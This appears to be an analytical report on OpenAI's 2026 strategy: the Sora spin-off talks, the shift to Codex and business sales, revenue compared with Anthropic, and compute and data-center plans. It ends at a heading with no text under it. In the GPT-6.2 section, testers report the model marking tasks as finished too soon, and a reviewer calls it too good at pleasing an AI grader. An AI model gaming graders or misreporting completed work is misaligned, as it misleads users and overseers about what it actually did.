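In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return under another company. OpenAI was negotiating with the startup Peebles founded with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a longtime Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. According to 智东西, the startup would adapt Sora and sell it to filmmakers as software or a service, and OpenAI would get shares in return. The two sides hadn't settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which AI companies normally guard closely.

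The talks suggest that OpenAI still thought Sora was valuable to professional users. The startup would sell the service, so it would presumably also pay for the chips. OpenAI could then own a share of a video business without using its own computing power.

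## The turn to coding and business customers, and its results

OpenAI took chips from Sora to sell more coding and business products. The shift brought in money, but later than expected from the growth in Codex's users. Business revenue hardly grew in the second quarter of 2026, then doubled in the third to about $5 billion. In the fall OpenAI's total sales stopped growing, and Anthropic was still selling far more.

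### The instruction to refocus

Fidji Simo gave the warning about "side quests" at an all-hands meeting in the second week of March, days after the first report that OpenAI had dropped the Texas expansion. She also told staff to "nail productivity in general and particularly productivity on the business front", according to Gizmodo's summary of a leak to the Wall Street Journal.

This was OpenAI's second refocus in a little over three months. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman declared the "code red" in early December 2025, he told staff to improve ChatGPT first and put off other work, including advertising. After that effort to keep ChatGPT's users, the March refocus aimed to win business customers from Anthropic. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) called this a notable switch for the company that had made ChatGPT synonymous with AI.

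Evans (2026), a technology analyst, covered the news under the heading "OpenAI re-re-refocuses" and doubted that refocusing would help much. Evans saw the side projects, which had also included two app platforms and medical research, as experiments to find something more durable than a commodity model, which customers can easily swap for a rival's. If that is right, dropping the experiments leaves a company even more dependent on having the best model at any given moment.

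By mid-May OpenAI had also shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT and halted its OpenAI for Science unit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Shelving the adult mode is a poor example of OpenAI narrowing its focus, because staff, advisers and investors had objected to it.

The management changes are better evidence that the refocus was real. Simo went on medical leave in early April, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over the product teams. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special projects, including the planned joint venture with private equity firms, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported. In May Brockman's role became permanent, and he merged the ChatGPT, Codex and API teams "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future", according to a memo quoted in EMARKETER's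 *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who had built Codex, now ran the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT while it grew to 900 million weekly users, moved to business products. Codex had only a few million users at the time, far fewer than the product Sottiaux took over.

Nobody has published how many other chips or people moved to Codex along with Sora's. Brockman said on a podcast that spring that OpenAI's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line", which suggests the company was short of chips even for the products it had decided to keep.

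### One app for chat, code and browsing

In March the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would combine three separate products, ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, into a desktop "superapp", and that executives were choosing areas to deprioritize while they built it (MacRumors, *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser*, 2026). "Fragmentation has been slowing us down," Simo wrote in a memo quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. OpenAI confirmed the plan when it announced its funding round on March 31.

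OpenAI planned to build its super app on Codex, its coding agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself). The Codex team had come to think that such an agent would be useful for most office work. Heath (2026) interviewed the team for *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* in the week Sora closed. Codex's product lead, Alexander Embiricos, wanted to bring the agent to ChatGPT's users without making them learn anything new.

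OpenAI hoped that people who used ChatGPT at home would also want it at work, which would make it easier to sell to their employers. Its consumer base was one clear advantage over Anthropic, which has far fewer consumer users. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) describes a second product, Frontier, which is for the employers themselves and lets a company build and manage agents across its own systems.

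The combined app arrived on July 9. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent built on Codex that makes spreadsheets, slides and documents and can work on a project for hours. The same day, OpenAI moved the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop version and began retiring its Atlas browser, nine months after launching it. OpenAI planned to shut Atlas down on August 9 and keep the browser's ability to act on web pages in the new app, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).

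### Why AI companies want coding customers

Most people who chat with an AI model don't pay for it. In November 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and about 100 million subscribers. Its consumer business brought in roughly $5 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.40 per user per month.

Coding customers pay more because they use more tokens. A chatbot writes one answer to a question, while a coding agent reads through a company's files, writes some code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps a hundred times. If a model's price is $2 per million tokens, a chat answer of 1,000 tokens brings in a fifth of a cent, and a coding job that takes two million tokens brings in $4. The coding job also needs far more computing, so it isn't necessarily more profitable per chip, but the customer pays for all the computing and can often see what the job was worth.

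虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese account of Codex's recovery, argues that chief information officers are more willing to pay for an agent that does part of their company's production work because the company can measure the return. It also points out that customers who are charged by use can't predict their bills and may turn to cheaper open models.

Programmers can also check an agent's work more easily than most professionals can. They have clear tasks and existing code, and they can run a test to see whether the agent has finished. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives this as the reason programmers took up agents before other office workers. Easy checking also helps in training, because a computer can mark millions of attempts at a programming problem by running them, whereas an expert or another AI model has to judge a legal memo, and either can be wrong.

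A good coding model also speeds up the company that made it. Anthropic said in May that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and Sottiaux told Heath that he no longer wrote any code himself. But OpenAI's employees began making so many code changes that they caused outages in internal systems, Palazzolo reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback*. Still, if AI companies are racing to build better models, a tool that helps them do it is worth having even before anyone buys it, an argument that didn't apply to Sora's app.

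### Codex's users and OpenAI's business sales

Codex grew very quickly, but OpenAI changed what it was counting halfway through the year.

| 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | about 0.6 million | Codex |
| March 31 | over 2 million | Codex |
| April 8 | 3 million | Codex |
| June 2 | over 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
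| Late August | about 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The figures up to June are more impressive because people had to seek out a separate product. About 20% of those users were knowledge workers such as analysts, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). From July, the count included anyone who tried the new agent inside ChatGPT. The 40 million users that 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reported in October are only about 3% of ChatGPT's users, so the total could keep rising for some time even if no more programmers joined.

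(In August Sottiaux described the 20 million as Codex users, while internal figures that CNBC obtained gave about the same number for all of OpenAI's coding and work agents. By then Codex was part of ChatGPT, and the distinction may not have meant much inside the company.)

The July launch also strained OpenAI's computers. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours and that Altman warned of service problems. OpenAI's engineers made the software more efficient to get about 10% more capacity for each subscriber. Hours after OpenAI announced its seven millionth user, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%.

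Revenue did not follow the same trend as user numbers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on November 10 that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and now made up half of the $10 billion total, and that consumer revenue had grown 20% (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Revenue for earlier quarters can be calculated from these figures.

| Revenue in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
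|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (calculated) | at least 2.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| OpenAI, consumer (calculated) | at most 3.4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI, total | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Anthropic, total | 4.8 | 11.6 | about 17 |

(The first-quarter split uses OpenAI's statement in March that business made up more than 40% of revenue. The second-quarter split comes from halving $5 billion, and it fits Friar's 20% for consumers almost exactly.)

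In the quarter after the refocus, consumers supplied most of OpenAI's growth. Business sales rose by at most $0.2 billion on these rounded figures, while Codex's weekly users more than doubled over the same months. Some of those users were on free allowances, large companies take months to sign contracts, and OpenAI may count individual programmers who pay for ChatGPT as consumers, any of which could help explain the gap. Judging the new strategy by Codex's user numbers in June would have greatly overstated what it was earning.

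In March OpenAI predicted that business revenue would match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, and it did so in the third quarter, about a quarter early. Friar credited coding, cybersecurity and Dots, a platform of agents for companies. Brockman told a conference on November 4 that business customers already supplied most of OpenAI's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). That is more than the half Friar reported, but Brockman may have been using annualized revenue at the end of the quarter, when the business share would have been higher.

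### Anthropic's lead and how each company counts revenue

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, when OpenAI's was around $25 billion, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that an accounting choice "inflated" Anthropic's figure.

The companies do count revenue from cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, including Amazon's share. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI records only what is left after Microsoft's share. If each customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $80.

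In April, this accounting difference could have decided which company was ahead. If cloud companies were keeping a sixth of Anthropic's $30 billion, the two were level. By the third quarter, Anthropic reported about $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, so cloud companies would have had to keep 41% of all Anthropic's sales, including direct sales, to make the two level. If we guess that half of its sales went through clouds that kept 30%, Anthropic would still have had about $14.5 billion. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) adds that OpenAI reports only its own share of sales in some partner channels but not all, so the two companies' methods differ less than Dresser's memo implies.

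Skeptics also questioned Anthropic's early figures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had $4.8 billion in first-quarter sales but noted that its accounting methods were unclear, and Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* emphasized that point. The objection is weaker now that Anthropic has begun reporting its results for its IPO. OpenAI's figures are now less certain than Anthropic's because they mostly come from unnamed people and executives' remarks.

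The comparison looks worse for OpenAI when limited to business customers, at $5 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion. But this overstates Anthropic's lead, because the $17 billion includes subscriptions sold to individuals. (杨's article wrongly says Anthropic has no consumer business.) Even so, OpenAI's business sales would be close to Anthropic's only if individual subscriptions and cloud companies' cuts made up a large part of the $17 billion.

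OpenAI's growth rate caught up with Anthropic's in the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's rose 18% and nearly 50% in the same quarters. Anthropic's lead in dollars still widened, from about $5 billion to $7 billion, because it was growing almost as fast from a larger base.

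Codex's rivalry with Claude Code is only part of this. Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, then leveled off, reaching $15.1 billion on August 10, according to estimates by the data firm TickerTrends in 字母榜's article. Over the four weeks to that date, it grew 5.2%, while Codex grew 20.8%. But Claude Code accounts for less than a quarter of Anthropic's total annualized revenue, which was about $65 billion at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

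The rest came mostly from selling access to the models. By April Anthropic had added $21 billion since the end of 2025, while Claude Code's total revenue was a little over $6 billion at the end of March. Claude Code therefore doesn't explain most of Anthropic's rise, contrary to the common account, which Malik gave in March. OpenAI could win over every Claude Code user and still be behind Anthropic. Coding may still have been the main reason for the rise, because many of the companies that buy the models directly also use them for programming.

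Friar drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's success, saying OpenAI needed to sell through more cloud companies. Its old contract with Microsoft had held it back, and she expected wider distribution to help a lot in 2027. If she is right, some of OpenAI's weakness with business customers had little to do with side quests.

Google threatened OpenAI's consumer business, which the March refocus had made a lower priority. In the year to May, ChatGPT's share of web visits to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to Similarweb figures in The Next Web's article. The damage was limited because the market was growing and OpenAI's consumer revenue kept rising. By late November, Google was also competing for developers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Google's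 new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, Bloomberg credited "competitive new AI models", steep price cuts and agents with restoring the company's momentum. GPT-6 probably accounts for only a small part of the third quarter's growth. Brockman said annualized revenue rose 70% that quarter. By late August it had already risen 35%, and business revenue had risen 50%, according to figures CNBC obtained. The model on sale then was GPT-5.6, released on July 9 with ChatGPT Work.

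GPT-6.2 followed on November 17 in two versions, Astra for hard professional tasks and the cheaper Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, according to OpenAI's results reported in 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall, just behind Fable 5.2. The results on the firm's index for coding agents were more worrying for a company that had reorganized itself around coding: Astra only matched its predecessor, and Sol lost three points.

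Many people who tried the model disliked it. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of pointless loops, confusing answers and tasks marked as finished too soon. One developer "genuinely hated" parts of it and still preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised the way it operates a computer. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions, most of them negative, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thought the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted, and was too good at pleasing an AI grader.

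OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed improvements it made just before the release. That may be true of the first reviews, but Mowshowitz wrote ten days later. Altman more or less accepted the complaint, writing that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. The Wall Street Journal partly blamed GPT-6.2, but the model is unlikely to be the main reason, because it had been out for only 13 days and sales had apparently been flat for weeks before its release. A bad reception is more likely to reduce revenue in December and after, once customers have had time to leave.

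OpenAI's own prices may have done more to hold revenue down. GPT-6.2 Astra does the tasks in Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of what the previous model cost, so a customer who switches has to run more than three times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn as much as before. Keverenge notes that OpenAI had been pursuing cheaper models since September, with GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Terra. Low prices helped it win customers in the summer, and they could easily have held revenue down in the fall even as people used the models more. OpenAI hasn't published usage figures that would settle this.

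Evans's warning from March now looks more credible. Developers moved from Claude Code to Codex in large numbers within about half a year, mainly because the models and the app had improved, and they can move back just as easily.

### Whether OpenAI really narrowed

OpenAI was expanding its advertising business in the same month that Simo warned against distractions. Altman had put the business off in December, but a pilot was running by early 2026. By March 31 the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, which took under six weeks. That was less than half a percent of OpenAI's sales. In December OpenAI told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly" but gave no figure.

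OpenAI also kept starting new projects. On April 2, about three weeks after the all-hands meeting, Simo announced that the company was buying a talk show, TBPN. Cybersecurity products, under the name Daybreak, became another major effort. According to eWeek, the Financial Times reported that the combined app would steer users toward partners such as Canva and Booking.com, which sounds similar to the shopping OpenAI was supposed to be leaving behind. The company had halted OpenAI for Science, but it then advertised GPT-6.2 as the best model for scientists. By December, it described itself to Fortune as an "increasingly diversified business".

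Some of this fits the March instruction better than it seems to. Cybersecurity customers are businesses, and finding flaws in software is closely related to writing it. Advertisements bring in money from users who don't pay, and because they appear in a product OpenAI already runs, they need few extra chips, unlike Sora's videos. The talk show is harder to justify as part of any focus, although it wouldn't have used much compute.

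OpenAI narrowed its apps much more than its business. It went from several products to one main app centered on Codex, and put the people who made Codex in charge of that app. But half of its revenue still came from consumers, and it had more ways of making money in December than in March. "Side quests" seems to have meant products that took chips or engineers away from coding, and OpenAI was willing to add products that didn't.

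## Whether OpenAI's computing plans shrank

OpenAI's computing plans grew during 2026. Its forecast of spending to 2030 was at least a quarter higher in July than in February, and the capacity it had contracted or announced roughly tripled between January and November. "Retrenchment" fairly describes what happened at three sites and to OpenAI's earlier hope of owning data centers, but not its computing plans as a whole.

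### Four spending totals

Altman gave the first total in the fall of 2025, about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years for roughly 30 GW. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. On July 22 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had raised this forecast to about $750 billion, according to a Hong Kong news item, now財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026). The Financial Times reported in September that a July company presentation, prepared for a computing deal, gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

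| Date and origin | Total | Period | Described as | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025, Altman | about $1.4 trillion | eight years | infrastructure commitments | $175 billion |
| February 2026, OpenAI to investors | about $600 billion | to 2030 | compute | $120 billion |
| July 2026, Wall Street Journal | about $750 billion | to 2030 | compute | $150 billion |
| July 2026, company presentation | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | compute and infrastructure | $171 billion |

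The February total was 57% below Altman's $1.4 trillion, but it covered three fewer years. Spread evenly over eight years, Altman's total is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion by the end of 2030. On that assumption, $525 billion of the $800 billion drop came from counting fewer years, and only $275 billion was a real cut.

OpenAI's spending would rise over the course of the plan rather than stay level, though, because the data centers open gradually. If it grew by 23% a year, the first five years of the original plan would have cost almost exactly $600 billion, and OpenAI would have cut nothing. Its actual cloud spending grew much faster, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute the leading AI companies use.

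So the February total could be little more than the old plan without its last three years. There may also have been a real cut, since OpenAI presented the total as a more moderate target. But OpenAI has never published a year-by-year version of either plan, so nobody can calculate the size of any cut from the two headline numbers.

The later rise is easier to measure because the periods match. The July presentation's total was 43% above February's. Stan cautions that the February figure was for compute and the July one for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the gap could be a matter of definition. The Journal's figure suggests how large that part might be. OpenAI is unlikely to have had two plans $106 billion apart in the same month, so $750 billion and $856 billion are probably the same plan, counted more and less broadly. In that case the increase since February was closer to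 25%. (The labels aren't very reliable either. Ghaffary's report in February described the $600 billion as infrastructure spending.)

OpenAI's signed deals also include spending after 2030, which a total ending that year would leave out. Besides more than $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft, OpenAI has agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. The three deals add up to nearly $690 billion, more than the February forecast. But the companies haven't published a timetable for the Microsoft spending, and the Amazon agreement runs well past 2030, so OpenAI could have kept every contract and still told investors it would spend $600 billion through 2030.

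### Gigawatts running and under contract

OpenAI says it had 0.2 GW of capacity running at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to the power drawn by the computers alone, and estimates that the 1.9 GW was equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

OpenAI hasn't released a figure for the end of 2026, but the Abilene campus gives a minimum. The six buildings that have probably started up there since last winter add about 0.6 GW of server power, for a total of at least 2.5 GW, provided OpenAI gave up nothing elsewhere. (FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* projected only 2.2 GW for the end of 2027. It seems to have counted mostly the Stargate sites, and missed the capacity OpenAI was already renting from Microsoft and others.)

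OpenAI's contracted capacity grew much faster. On April 29, less than three weeks after the UK pause, OpenAI announced that it had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, meeting a goal it had set for 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that more than 3 GW of this came in the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had only contracted for this capacity, and that 2 GW of the newest 3 GW came from Amazon.

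Subtracting 3 GW from 10 GW leaves about 7 GW at the end of January, which matches what OpenAI had planned the previous September. After April, OpenAI announced 3.2 GW in Georgia, about 8 GW in Ohio and 0.46 GW from the cloud company TensorWave. If none of this capacity overlaps, adding it to the 10 GW brings the total to nearly 22 GW.

| | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.9 GW | at least 2.5 GW |
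| Planned at US sites where work was under way | over 9 GW at seven sites | about 8 GW at six sites, not counting Georgia and Ohio |
| Contracted or announced | about 7 GW | nearly 22 GW |

(The middle row comes from Epoch AI's count of the Stargate sites in April. The later figure just subtracts Abilene, on the assumption that it is finished. The last row mixes two kinds of gigawatt, since the Ohio figure counts only the computers' power and the others may count the whole site's.)

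OpenAI's target for 2030 was higher still, at 30 GW, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The figure comes from a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame," which OpenAI sent investors on April 8, the day before it paused Stargate UK. Altman had given about the same capacity for the $1.4 trillion. So between the fall and April, the forecast in dollars fell by more than half while the target in gigawatts stayed about the same.

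A rough calculation shows that the two can be consistent. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had about 1.25 GW on average, so each gigawatt cost around $13 billion a year. Oracle's contract, at $60 billion a year for 4.5 GW, works out to the same price. Growing at a steady rate from 1.9 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030 would take 52 gigawatt-years, equivalent to running one gigawatt for 52 years. That would cost about $680 billion at the same price. The February forecast is slightly below this amount, and the July forecasts are comfortably above it.

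The 30 GW target is still the least certain of these figures. A person familiar with the plans told taekim that OpenAI had identified 8 GW and had a "line of sight" on another 14 GW, which left 8 GW with no obvious source. Projects in Georgia and Ohio have since filled some of that gap, but neither will be complete until 2032. Quartz (2026) reported from the same memo that OpenAI expected a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts within a year. This is very unlikely to mean running capacity, because that would have had to grow more than fivefold.

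Suppliers may also be unable to deliver everything OpenAI has ordered. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive recently said supply could meet only about 70% of demand, and that most of the 6 GW OpenAI has contracted from Oracle is still in development. They also cite a September 9 New York Times report in which an unnamed person described OpenAI as still very short of compute.

### Renting instead of building

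Several commentators saw a change in how OpenAI gets its compute. The headline of *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the Ohio deal the end of a "pivot from building to renting compute". Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a move away from relying mainly on Stargate and toward Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

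OpenAI had built almost no data centers of its own, so "pivot" is too strong a word for giving up its plans to build them. Its cloud partners own virtually all the compute it uses, according to Epoch AI. In January 2026, OpenAI was still working with SoftBank's SB Energy on data centers of its own design, partly to cut costs, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By April, OpenAI wrote on its blog that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve".

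OpenAI now counts 2 GW from Amazon toward the goal it set for Stargate, although Stargate was meant to invest in new data centers and OpenAI is only a customer of Amazon's cloud. Without Amazon, OpenAI would have had a little over 8 GW in April, short of the milestone it said it had reached.

The choice between owning and renting involves several trade-offs, and the cost estimates below are per gigawatt of server power.

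| | Owning | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The owner picks the design and the chips | The provider usually picks them, though a large tenant can bargain |
| Speed | Years, for land, power and construction | Quick if the provider has space; otherwise the tenant waits too |
| Cash up front | about $44 billion | little or none |
| Cost per year | about $8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| If demand falls short | The owner loses its investment but can sell or let the site | The tenant owes rent until the contract ends |

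On these estimates, renting costs about 50% more per year than owning. Part of the difference is the provider's profit, and part compensates it for the risk that the chips will lose value early. Owning would cost about as much as renting if the chips lasted only three years, so a tenant who could return them by then would lose nothing by renting. Under a contract of five years or more, OpenAI pays the higher price and still has to keep the chips as they age. It accepts this mainly because it can't come up with $44 billion for every gigawatt.

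How flexible renting is depends almost entirely on the length of the contract. OpenAI wrote that working with partners would "preserve optionality", but its deal with TensorWave, for 457 MW of capacity using AMD's chips, lasts six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. The Ohio lease lasts 20 years, according to OpenAI's announcement, though Axios reported ten. A company that doesn't know how much compute it will need in 2040 takes a large risk by signing a lease that long, even if someone else owns the building.

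The Ohio terms protect OpenAI during construction, but protect it much less from low demand afterward. OpenAI (2026) announced that it will start paying only when completed capacity becomes available, so SB Energy bears the cost of delays. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that an exceptional site can serve other customers if the first one leaves. That is reasonable if only OpenAI runs into trouble, since Microsoft quickly took the space OpenAI turned down in Texas. It is less convincing if demand for AI disappoints in general, because every provider will then be looking for new tenants at once.

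OpenAI seems more interested in controlling chips than buildings. 鲍 and 张 report that it is designing its own chips with Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 GW of the first one, Jalapeno, in its 2027 financial year. Custom chips could give OpenAI back some of the control it loses by renting data centers, but only where the owners agree to install them. The Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's chips.

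OpenAI also hasn't ruled out owning data centers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that in November the company promised to cover the power costs of future American campuses that it "owns and operates". OpenAI wouldn't need to make that promise if it had decided to rent everything, although it will owe nothing if it never builds those campuses.

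### Chris Malone's departure

OpenAI's head of data centers, Chris Malone, left in August. Hess (2026), in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, noted that the timing was awkward because the company was investing heavily in infrastructure and preparing for an IPO. Reports differ on how long Malone had been there. According to Compute Forecast, he started in March 2025, two months after OpenAI announced Stargate and 17 months before he left.

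OpenAI had already divided most of Malone's job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Malone's departure may therefore have completed an internal reorganization and have little to do with the size of OpenAI's plans. It fits fairly well with OpenAI's shift to leaving construction to SB Energy and Oracle, which gives a head of data centers less to do.

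In October Sachin Katti, who had explained the Texas decision in March, also stopped running compute and became an adviser. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave the compute and data center units to Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at Elon Musk's xAI. xAI is known for building its own data centers very fast, so the choice of Ruddarraju suggests that OpenAI was still interested in how data centers get built.

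### Sites that went ahead

Work continued at the American sites that OpenAI had chosen in 2025, and it added two very large ones.

- **Port Washington, Wisconsin.** Vantage and Oracle are developing this site for OpenAI. In late April the three companies made a joint donation to a local schools foundation, and in August Compute Forecast still listed the site as under active development.
- **New Mexico.** This site was under construction in September, and Oracle will own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, about three times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.
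- **Effingham County, Georgia.** OpenAI announced this 3.2 GW campus, Project Camellia, in July. It expects the first few hundred megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032.
- **Pike County, Ohio.** In August OpenAI leased about 8 GW of server capacity on the grounds of a former uranium plant. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

Reports differ on the price of the Georgia campus. IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026) puts it at $20 billion, while now財經 puts it at over $30 billion. The 3.2 GW campus would cost $160 billion at Stargate's average of $50 billion per gigawatt, so both figures must leave out the chips. The higher figure works out at about $9.4 billion per gigawatt, which is normal for buildings alone. The lower figure is too low even for the buildings, so it may cover only part of the project.

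The Ohio campus would account for more than a third of everything OpenAI has contracted or announced, but it is far from certain. SB Energy can supply the first 800 MW largely through the existing grid, but needs new power plants and transmission lines for the other nine-tenths. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on the lines. OpenAI states that development also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times estimate that the full project could cost as much as $500 billion. Nvidia's guarantee covers only about the first half of the capacity.

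Local opposition also threatens these plans. Three residents of Effingham County have sued over the Georgia campus, alleging that officials advanced it without enough public scrutiny. On November 3 voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI data centers. Two days later OpenAI promised to stop asking local officials for broad non-disclosure agreements and to publish construction plans before building, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It also offered "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if it cancels or delays a project. Those would make dropping a site more expensive than it was in the spring, when OpenAI could do so for almost nothing.

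### Norway and the United Arab Emirates

Stargate Norway went ahead with Microsoft as its customer instead of OpenAI. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had dropped the site entirely, which is true of the contract. Even if OpenAI ends up using some of the chips through Microsoft, the site is effectively no longer an OpenAI project.

The status of Stargate UAE is less clear. OpenAI announced it in May 2025 as a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The cluster is part of a planned 5 GW campus. According to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*, the Emirati company G42 was still promoting the campus when its chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke on a panel with OpenAI's Sarah Friar. Neither Keegan nor The Decoder included the UAE in their April lists of OpenAI's retreats. That suggests the project was still active then, but it doesn't show that the first 200 MW opened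 on time.

### When the new capacity arrives

OpenAI passed up about 0.8 GW of server power in Texas, Britain and Norway. Since then it has announced nearly 12 GW, about 15 times as much, in Georgia and Ohio and through the TensorWave deal.

The comparison is less favorable to OpenAI when it includes dates, which matter to a company short of compute. The Texas expansion could have had power in 2027, and OpenAI had discussed the first British chips for early 2026. Georgia and Ohio won't supply anything before 2028. OpenAI may have covered the gap with Amazon's 2 GW and the sites Katti mentioned, but it hasn't published a schedule that would show whether it did. Its plans may have shrunk a little for 2027 and grown a lot for 2030.

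OpenAI was signing new contracts in the same weeks that it was dropping sites. It added more than 3 GW in the 90 days from the end of January, the same period in which it made the Texas, British and Norwegian decisions. A general lack of money is unlikely to explain those decisions, because it would have stopped the new deals too. But two-thirds of the new capacity came from Amazon, which was investing up to $50 billion in OpenAI at the time. That investment helped OpenAI afford the deal, and neither Oracle nor Nscale could offer anything similar.

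## Whether OpenAI could pay for its plans

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI had enough money to cover about two years of expected cash burn, but not nearly enough for everything it planned by 2030. By December it was burning cash almost twice as fast as it had forecast, its revenue had stopped growing, and investors were slow to give it more money. It still had over $100 billion. Most of that trouble began in the second half of the year, so it can't explain decisions OpenAI made between February and April.

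### Money in the spring

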